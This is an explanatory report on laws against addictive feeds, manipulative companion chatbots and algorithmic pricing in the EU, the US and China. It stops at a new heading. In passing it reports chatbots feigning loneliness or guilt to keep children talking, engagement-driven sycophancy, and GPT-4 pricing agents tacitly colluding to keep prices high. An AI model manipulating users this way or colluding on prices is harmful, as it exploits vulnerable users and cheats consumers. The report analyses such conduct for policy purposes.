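Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to adopt any design or practice that is "intended or likely" to make minors use them compulsively or too much. The word "likely" matters, because a regulator wouldn't need an incriminating memo. Galissaire lists the features that the article identifies:

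- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications that draw minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- streaks and other devices that make users return regularly or lose a benefit

Article 10 prohibits a platform's recommender system from exploiting a minor's vulnerability or attention, according to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026). The system must give the most weight to preferences the minor has stated. Recommendations based on implicit signals from the minor's behaviour must be off by default, and the platform may not use personal data from outside the service.

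These rules come closer to regulating an optimisation target than California's law on addictive feeds, which restricts the information a feed may use about a user. But they may still leave a gap. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a platform that she likes football, and the platform puts the football videos that hold adults longest at the top of her feed. It has used no implicit signals from her, but its target is still watch time. A regulator would have to argue that this exploits her attention or is likely to encourage excessive use. That argument could well succeed, but it would be harder to make than showing that the platform used a banned signal.

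Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate their recommenders with measures of quality, safety and mental health. This could affect which version of a feed a company launches, a decision that often matters as much as the ranking formula. A company testing two feeds on teenagers would have to measure more than how long each one kept them. However, Rijo mentions no minimum weight for the new measures, so a company might record them as required and still launch the feed with the longer sessions.

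Addictive design also helps determine which services the age limit covers. Article 6 applies to a service with any one of five risky characteristics, including recommendations based on profiling and features that enable uninterrupted consumption. In principle, a platform could accept younger users by dropping all five, but Dreyer notes that every platform with a wide reach now has at least one, so the limit would apply almost everywhere. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a cap of one hour a day.

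The design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the person was over 18. An adult who refused an age check might therefore get the teenagers' version, with no autoplay and no feed built from viewing habits. This would protect some adults as well, but adults who wanted those features would have to prove their age to get them.

Regulators would enforce the platform rules through the DSA's existing procedures. The maximum fine would be 6 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). Article 14 of the proposal sets separate rules for chatbots. The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the member states agree (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

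### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly, without each member state having to pass its own law as it must under a directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the main reason for switching to a regulation is enforcement, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

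The proposal treats manipulative interfaces more strictly than addictive features. Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and an annex lists ten practices that are always unlawful. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives the examples of fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

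Article 17 covers addictive features, meaning those that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, and names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. For the most part, companies may keep these features on as long as they provide an off switch. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission could update the rules in Articles 10 and 17 through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these measures itself, under powers that a law gives it, so it could respond to a new kind of feature without waiting for a new law.

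A company that failed to provide the switch would automatically be acting unfairly, because the proposal treats any breach of its digital chapter as unfair. In other cases, an authority would apply the general test for unfairness. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care that consumers can expect from a professional and is likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" that they wouldn't otherwise have made. This raises a difficulty for free apps, since nobody has bought anything.

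Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance had already interpreted the old directive this way, but the guidance was not binding. If a company's A/B test showed that autoplay lengthened the average session from 20 minutes to 26, an authority could argue that autoplay caused people to decide to stay when they otherwise would not have, even if none of them spent any money. The authority would still have to show that the company had fallen short of professional care. The company could reply that people were glad of the extra six minutes, and the test result alone couldn't settle whether they were, because it measures only time.

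The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements across the EU. When national authorities act together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for such a broad interface redesign. The DSA took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the EU would adopt the Digital Fairness Act around September 2028, and the rules on off switches would apply from late 2029.

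### What the AI Act adds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Recommenders and chatbots count as AI systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

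The ban covers a system that distorts behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. But a system breaches the ban only if it also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Leaving Facebook or Instagram improved people's mood only slightly on average, so a regulator would struggle to show that an ordinary feed significantly harms the typical adult. Cases about vulnerable groups are more promising. The Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A small harm that builds up over months can also count.

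The AI Act therefore adds a heavy penalty for extreme cases, while the two proposals would cover far more ordinary products.

| Law | Status | Main rule on addictive design | Maximum fine (share of worldwide turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks | 6% |
| AI Act | Ban in force | No manipulation or exploitation that is likely to cause significant harm | 7%, or €35 million if higher |
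| KIDS Act | Proposal | Addictive features banned for minors; implicit signals off by default | 6% |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Consumers can switch addictive features off | 6% |

### How much an off switch achieves

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights association EDRi, objects that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended.

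The choice of default could matter more than anything else in Article 17. If only one user in ten ever changes a setting, offering an off switch removes autoplay for 10 per cent of users, while turning it off by default removes it for 90 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented but probably reasonable, because few people change settings of any kind.

The Commission's own case against TikTok also supports her argument. The Commission told TikTok that tools which users can easily dismiss don't reduce the risk enough, then proposed a consumer law that depends on users finding and using a tool. The tools differ somewhat, because a switch that stays off needs only one decision, whereas users must decide every night whether to follow a reminder. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set limits on their own future use did cut it substantially, but a switch helps only those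 who recognise that they have a problem.

She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. This is weak evidence of public opinion, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. The best argument for leaving the features on by default is Allcott and colleagues' estimate that adults want most of their social media use.

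Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the right to refuse difficult to use and people blamed the law. The proposal contains some protection against this. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, and the list of banned practices would stop a company from repeatedly asking whether a user wants autoplay back. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a company could cite its off switch as a defence when an authority accuses it of manipulation. If it could, Article 17 might make some designs harder to challenge than they are now.

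### Vague terms and overlapping laws

ITIF (2026), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects to the word "addictive". It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally cover books and television.

The clinical objection is weaker than it sounds, because the legal definition doesn't depend on a diagnosis. A practice can be unfair to consumers without making them ill, as with a subscription that is almost impossible to cancel. But ITIF is right that "excessive" needs a baseline. An hour a day may be too much for someone who meant to spend ten minutes and reasonable for someone who meant to spend two hours. One workable baseline would be how much time users intended to spend, which researchers can estimate by asking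 them in advance or letting them set limits. Without a baseline, companies will have to guess how much use is too much, and cautious ones may remove features that people like.

Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. This is partly true for manipulation, since Article 25 of the DSA already bans manipulative interfaces. But that article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the older consumer directive. The new Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but says such design has still spread because authorities have to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time.

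Galissaire warns that the same feature could soon fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law. For an endless feed shown to a 16-year-old, Article 35 of the DSA requires effective measures against the risk, Article 9 of the KIDS Act would ban the feed unless it had meaningful breaks, and the Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch. A company could obey all three by adding meaningful breaks and an off switch. Enforcement is a harder problem, because different authorities could investigate the same feed and disagree about whether a break was meaningful. The KIDS Act calls on them to coordinate.

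Some researchers think that lists of features miss the underlying problem. Before the Commission published its proposal, DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) urged it to ban design that systematically puts a provider's commercial interests above users' autonomy. Such a ban could have covered the optimisation target itself, for adults as well as children. It would also have been very hard to apply, because almost every business designs its product to make money, and a court would have to decide when doing so comes at the customer's expense. The Commission chose narrower rules that a company can follow by changing a menu, and the company may still optimise an adult's feed for watch time.

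## What may companion chatbots not be designed to do?

The limits depend mainly on the user's age. From July 2027, California will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to have feelings when talking to children, showing romantic interest in them or suggesting that they need to come back often. For adults, the American laws now in force require little more than a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a plan for users who mention suicide. California's legislators repeatedly drafted wording aimed at engagement itself, but none of it became law.

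California law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not by how its maker advertises it. The system must give human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to cover some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Eichen writes in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that broader laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation.

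JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states because it uses a narrower category. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

The rules differ in what they regulate. The table gives an example of each kind, all from California.

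| What the rule regulates | Example | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | SB 243 | A "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is not human | In force |
| Features and phrases | SB 1119 | No "suggesting the child needs to return frequently" | Enacted, starts July 2027 |
| Effects on users | SB 1119 | Companies must assess "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm" | Enacted, starts July 2027 |
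| The design goal | AB 1064 | No "optimizing engagement in a manner that supersedes" safety rules | Vetoed |

### Notices and break reminders

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out extra duties for a company that knows a user is a minor. The company must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

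New York's law has been in force since November 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that the law requires a notice at the start of each session and every three hours after that, for users of all ages. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that every state law on companion chatbots requires such reminders, and that some states require them every hour for minors.

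These rules cost companies little and barely change the product. Someone who opens a companion app ten times a day for 20 minutes spends more than three hours on it, but never sees the three-hour reminder because no single session lasts that long. A notice that the companion is a machine does little for people who already know this but are still attached to it. Under SB 243, a company could show a child the break reminder and then let the chatbot talk the child out of taking a break.

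For the first six months of 2027, California seems set to lose even its requirement that companies remind children to take breaks. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's provisions for minors when it takes effect on 1 January, but most of its new duties don't start until 1 July.

### Features and phrases

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lists 14 kinds of behaviour that companies must take "reasonable measures to prevent" when the user is a child. Several of them concern engagement or attachment:

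- talking the child out of a break, or giving the impression that the child ought to come back often
- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot may not send push notifications or carry memories from one conversation into the next, although companies with effective safeguards may turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17. A child may use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that no other state has default time limits like these. The daily limit applies to each company separately,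 so a child could spend two hours on ChatGPT and another two on Character.ai.

Colorado's HB 1263 bars companies from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase their engagement. Unpredictable rewards, which slot machines also use, give people a reason to keep checking. Washington's HB 2225 prohibits manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as feigning loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found replies like these in five of the six apps they tested.

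Washington and Oregon also let users sue. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) cites Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 as examples of a trend towards private suits, which earlier AI laws mostly left out. In New York, only the attorney general enforces the current law. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups S9051, a 2026 New York bill, with bills that would add private suits and limit the sharing of users' data.

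California has made private suits harder in one respect. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Under SB 1119, a child has to prove actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it is "serious emotional distress". Public prosecutors don't have to prove harm, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

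### Harmful effects

SB 1119 contains a weak rule about effects, which applies regardless of which words or features cause the harm. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risk that the chatbot will harm children and reasonably reduce any risk the company finds. The harms include severe psychological harm, but only harm that a company could foresee "to a reasonable child".

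That phrase could exclude the children who most need protection. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model gave harmful encouragement only to the 2 per cent of simulated users who rewarded it. A company might assess such a chatbot, find that a typical child would be fine, and conclude that the law requires nothing more. The list of harms also omits emotional dependence, so it counts only if it causes a listed harm.

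An earlier, much stronger version of the bill would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of these harms to a minor, according to successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026). A family could have argued that a chatbot breached this duty even if it had never used a forbidden phrase. The legislature removed the duty before passing the bill.

In the EU, Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act addresses minors' dependence on chatbots and chatbots' use of memory. One objection is that it does not expressly address how companies train their models. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on adults' return visits, then adds a filter that removes the clingiest replies for users under 18. The model would still have learned what brings people back, and the filter would have to catch every form of that behaviour. A regulator could argue that a duty to prevent dependence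 also covers training, since training produces the behaviour. The company would reply that the legislators could have said so, as they did for feeds in Article 10 of the same proposal, which specifies the signals a system may learn from.

### Engagement as the design goal

California came close several times to regulating the goal of increasing engagement. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version of SB 243 that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. This requirement would have protected adults as well as children, but it isn't in the law that Governor Newsom signed that October.

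AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed the same month, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm and optimising engagement in a way that overrode the bill's other safety rules. A company could still have trained a chatbot for longer sessions with children, as long as the safety rules took priority whenever the two conflicted.

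The June 2026 version of SB 1119 would have required companies to prevent replies so sycophantic that they were likely to impair the user's autonomy. It defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The Assembly committee's analysis cited a Stanford study which found that people trusted sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it more, so companies had a reason to keep the sycophancy. The final law doesn't define sycophancy, but requires companies to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

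This change makes violations easier to prove, because a court can recognise absurd praise in a transcript without asking why the company trained the model that way. But it narrows the rule. If a 15-year-old writes that all her friends secretly hate her and the chatbot agrees, it hasn't praised or flattered her. The June version could have covered that reply if the company used agreement to keep users talking.

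SB 1119 bans dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls that the law requires. The law defines a dark pattern broadly, as a design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice, and 42 state attorneys general used the term for sycophantic replies in a letter to AI developers. But while the ban prevents a company from hiding the parental settings, for example, it doesn't apply to the chatbot's personality.

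SB 1119's limits on the use of children's personal information could restrict training more than any of the rules above. A company may use this information only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service the child requested, keeping users safe and obeying the law. Training a reward model on which replies kept children talking is hard to justify under these purposes, though a company might call it maintenance. The company could still train on adults' conversations and offer the resulting model to children.

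China has regulated design goals more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies from setting up algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The ban covers users of all ages and applies to the model itself, but a company can still aim for more engagement as long as the model does not lead users into addiction.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Final rules followed in April 2026 and took effect in July, and their wording of this clause may differ.

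A rule about goals covers tactics that legislators didn't think of, but its reach depends on what counts as a goal. A company is unlikely to write that it wants dependent users, but it might well write that it wants more users to return within 30 days, and dependence is one way to achieve that. A regulator would have to show either that the company knew dependence was a way to meet its target, or that the rule covers targets that predictably produce dependence.

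### Bills that failed and bills that are pending

Two other California bills stalled in 2026. AB 2023 was very similar to SB 1119. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that it went to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119. Padilla's SB 300 went to the inactive file the same day, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). That bill dealt with sexually explicit material and with when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor, so its stalling made little difference to engagement targets.

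Congress is also considering chatbot bills. The best known, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A federal statute could also override, or pre-empt, state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to curb state regulation of AI. ABA Journal's *State Regulation* reports that the order set up an AI litigation task force in the Justice Department. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the statute is invalid. The administration is also to propose pre-emption to Congress, but the order exempts child safety protections from that proposal. JCOTS says this exemption led several states to focus on minors, which may partly explain why adults have so few protections.

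### A companion says "I missed you"

Suppose a user opens a companion app after a day away, and her companion writes "I missed you". The company has tested this greeting against "Welcome back" and found that it raised the share of users who returned the next day from 40 to 43 per cent.

If she is 15 and lives in California, the greeting is lawful today as long as the company gives the notices that SB 243 requires. From July 2027, it would probably be on the list of things companies must prevent. Missing someone is an emotion, so the chatbot implicitly claims to be capable of emotion. The list contains no exception for fiction, which would weaken a reply from the company that everyone understands a character's lines as fiction.

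The other items on the list are less certain to apply. "I missed you" only hints that she should come more often, whereas "Don't leave me alone that long again" would be an outright request. If the companion plays her boyfriend, the greeting could also simulate romantic interest. If the greeting arrives as a push notification while the app is closed, the company has also broken a default rule, unless a parent has turned notifications on. The rule on memory probably doesn't apply, because the app needs only the date of her last visit, but it would apply if the companion wrote "I missed hearing about your exams".

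A company has to take reasonable measures, so one stray sentence from a chatbot it had carefully trained and tested might not be a violation. In this case, the company chose the greeting itself. If 10,000 Californian children received it and a court found one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $50 million if the violations were negligent and $150 million if they were intentional. The girl could sue only if the greeting had caused her actual harm, which would be very hard to show from a three-word greeting.

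Washington's rule on feigned loneliness fits this case less well, because it concerns a child who is trying to leave, and this child has just come back. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, much would depend on whether the greeting was part of a pattern that made her dependent.

If the user is 30, the greeting doesn't breach California's or New York's chatbot law, provided she has received any notice they require. SB 1119 could still affect her indirectly, because a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections it gives children. A company that doesn't determine ages would have to drop the greeting for adults too. But the penalties are counted per affected child, so it is unclear what a prosecutor could collect over an adult's conversation. The EU's AI Act would apply only if the greeting was manipulative and reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which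 seems far-fetched for a single line.

The Chinese draft would treat the 15-year-old and the 30-year-old alike, and the company's test would matter more than what the company said. The test result shows that the company wanted users to return. Internal messages might show whether it also wanted them to become dependent.

Suppose the company replaces "I missed you" with "How did your exam go?" for a child whose parent has turned memory on. The new greeting raises next-day returns to 44 per cent, slightly more than the old one did. The chatbot no longer claims to have feelings, and a child may simply enjoy the question, but the company chose it for the same reason as before. A rule about phrases applies equally to a friendly question and a calculated one, so the company may keep testing greetings until it finds the permitted one that brings the most children back.

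### Breadth, lost benefits and parents' choices

Business groups object that the laws cover too much. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a chatbot an ordinary company uses to build brand loyalty could easily meet Washington's definition of a companion. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties in that state's SB 1119 overly prescriptive, and a group representing start-ups said the costs would fall disproportionately on small firms. The final law addresses some of these objections. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and chatbots that employers provide to their staff, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032.

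The ban on claiming emotion is broad. If a 16-year-old writes an adventure story with a chatbot, and the chatbot speaks as a frightened dragon, it isn't clear whether the chatbot has claimed to be capable of emotion. A cautious company might avoid the risk by making its characters flat or by excluding minors. Laws that control a chatbot's wording also face a serious risk under the First Amendment.

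Newsom vetoed AB 1064 mainly because of its breadth. In his veto message, which appears in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the behaviour the bill targeted "abhorrent" but didn't want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The bill's wording gave him some grounds for concern. A language model generates words by probability, so almost any model is foreseeably capable of producing something harmful once in a million conversations, and a company could have been certain of complying only by keeping children out. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the veto "deeply disappointing" and the bill "desperately needed", Newsday reported.

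SB 1119 replaced the test of what a chatbot is capable of with a duty to take reasonable measures, which won over some of the industry. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and said it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI can presumably comply while still targeting return visits, though its support doesn't prove that the law is weak.

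Supporters respond to the worry about lost benefits by saying that the rules target how companies design chatbots, not children's access to them. In its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026), Common Sense Media said that too many companion products are "built to keep kids hooked". Their argument is convincing for gift requests and guilt, since children lose nothing without them. It is less convincing for the limits on memory and time. A chatbot that forgets last week's algebra lesson is a worse tutor, and if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot, the two-hour limit applies to homework as well as romance.

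The law limits these drawbacks in several ways. A chatbot may remember educational settings and anything it needs to keep a child safe, and it may give information about abuse, neglect or bullying. It may also comfort an unhappy child, because the law only requires companies to stop it from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. In practice, it will be difficult to tell comfort from encouraging reliance. Telling a lonely child "You can always talk to me" might comfort her, but it might also keep her from talking to anyone else. Experiments haven't yet shown how much emotional reliance particular designs cause, so legislators had to guess where the benefits stop.

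SB 1119 lets parents turn on memory and notifications and change the time limits, but they can't permit any of the 14 kinds of behaviour it forbids, although some people think parents should decide all of this. The restriction is reasonable for sexual material, but harder to justify for a harmless remark such as "I missed you" from a cartoon character. The defaults also stay in place unless a parent links an account, so a 15-year-old whose parents won't do this can't have a chatbot that uses what she told it the day before.

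## When is optimising for profit itself unlawful?

A company may lawfully seek profit and give a computer that goal. Optimising for profit becomes unlawful when the company coordinates with competitors, or when it overrides something that a specific law protects, such as a patient's right to an individual medical decision or a warehouse worker's right to a break. Directors' duties to shareholders don't excuse either violation. In pricing, insurance and warehouse work, legislatures have mostly let companies aim for profit and restricted how they pursue it.

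### How prices can rise without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements between competitors to fix prices. A shop owner who sees a rival charge $10 and independently decides to charge the same has not made an agreement, so both shops may keep the price high for years without breaking the law.

High prices are hard to keep up this way, because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. A simulated market that economists have used in several experiments shows how large the temptation is. Two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 a unit, and the market's demand formula gives these results for one round of trading:

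| Prices | Units sold by each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | 47 | $22 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, $1.92 | 36 | $34 |
| One cuts to $1.66, the other stays at $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41 and $20 |

The firm that undercuts its rival gains about $7. But if the rival retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, each earns $22 a round instead of $34, so one round of retaliation costs the firm more than it gained. Firms that expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without discussing them.

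Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each price will earn over time. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. Two programs captured about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made, and four captured 56 per cent. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to high prices. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so they were unlikely to be a threat in a real shop.

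Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pairs of GPT-4 agents the same job and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit. The other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, with 300 rounds per run. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the one that only stressed profit led to higher prices and brought the firms close to a monopolist's total profit. The agents given that version also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the added words must have changed something other than the agents' knowledge.

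Part of the explanation is that the agents avoided price wars. Each agent wrote plans for its next round. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

The main results held when the firms faced different demand or used different pricing algorithms, and when the researchers used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. But the simulated market lacks most of the complications of a real one, and the researchers tested only one time horizon. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different kind of market, where firms choose how much of several products to sell, and found that agents divided the products between them. There is also some evidence from real markets.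 In 2024 Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software.

If two merchants each use such an agent in good faith, there may be no agreement for anyone to prosecute. A careful merchant might even ask the model first whether it would help sellers collude. Fish and colleagues got the answer "no" from ChatGPT in October 2024. They also quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was talking about what makes a compliance programme serious, and prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement.

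### The RealPage case

A court can more easily find an agreement when competitors knowingly send private data to the same software company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage the rents in their signed leases, their discounts and their expected vacancies, updated nightly. The software used the combined data to recommend prices to all of them. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

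According to the complaint, RealPage also encouraged landlords to accept its recommendations automatically, and its advisers pressed them to end offers such as a free month's rent. RealPage estimated that it controlled at least 80 per cent of the market for this kind of software. The government argued that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share their data and use the software to align rents, without needing to meet and choose a figure.

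RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". That can happen, because software that forecasts demand well may recommend a lower rent to fill an empty flat. Prosecutors pointed to a landlord who reported raising rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. Without a comparison with similar buildings, it's impossible to tell from that figure how much of the rise the software caused.

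RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) distinguishes between training a model and using it to price a particular flat, and the settlement restricts both. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* lists most of the other terms. RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions
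- train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from leases still in force
- avoid models that estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- stop surveying landlords for competitively sensitive information
- accept a court-appointed monitor

RealPage pays no financial penalty under its settlement with the DOJ, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Weld reports in *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit* that three large property companies also settled. The RealPage judgment needed court approval. By May 2026, the government had answered eight public comments and intended to request that approval (Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement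 Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026)).

RealPage's software may still maximise each landlord's revenue. Suppose three buildings advertise flats at $2,000 but have just signed leases at $2,050. RealPage may no longer use those signed rents to recommend $2,050 to a fourth building, but the fourth landlord can still see the advertised $2,000 and decide to match it.

### State laws on shared algorithms

New York passed a law in October 2025 that applies only to rental housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly using software that collects data on rents or lease terms from several landlords, analyses it and recommends what to charge. The law is broader than the RealPage settlement because it also covers public data. RealPage sued the next month, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

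California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. A business may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coerce another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to sue, since a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

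Two hotels in California could buy the same tool, let it read each other's public room rates and end up with high prices. The tool would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, but using it would be lawful unless someone could show an agreement or coercion. The law therefore doesn't clearly cover what happened in the experiments with GPT-4.

### Personalised prices

A company can also raise profit without help from competitors, by estimating what each customer would pay and setting individual prices. This can help or hurt customers. Suppose a product costs $40 to supply, and Ana would pay up to $100 for it. If Ben would pay up to $80, the most profitable single price is $80, and personalised pricing can cost Ana another $20. If Ben would pay only $60, the most profitable single price is $100, and personalised pricing lets him buy the product when he otherwise wouldn't.

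Legislators have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A federal judge rejected a retail association's free speech challenge to the act in October 2025. From the notice, Ana would learn that the company had used her data, but not that Ben paid $20 less.

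Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act goes further. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to process extra data to find out. A company that labels a customer as recently bereaved and charges her more for that reason would struggle to deny knowing she was vulnerable, but it could deny this much more easily if its model had learned the same pattern without a label. Personalised pricing would remain lawful under this article for most adults.

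### When an insurer saves by refusing care

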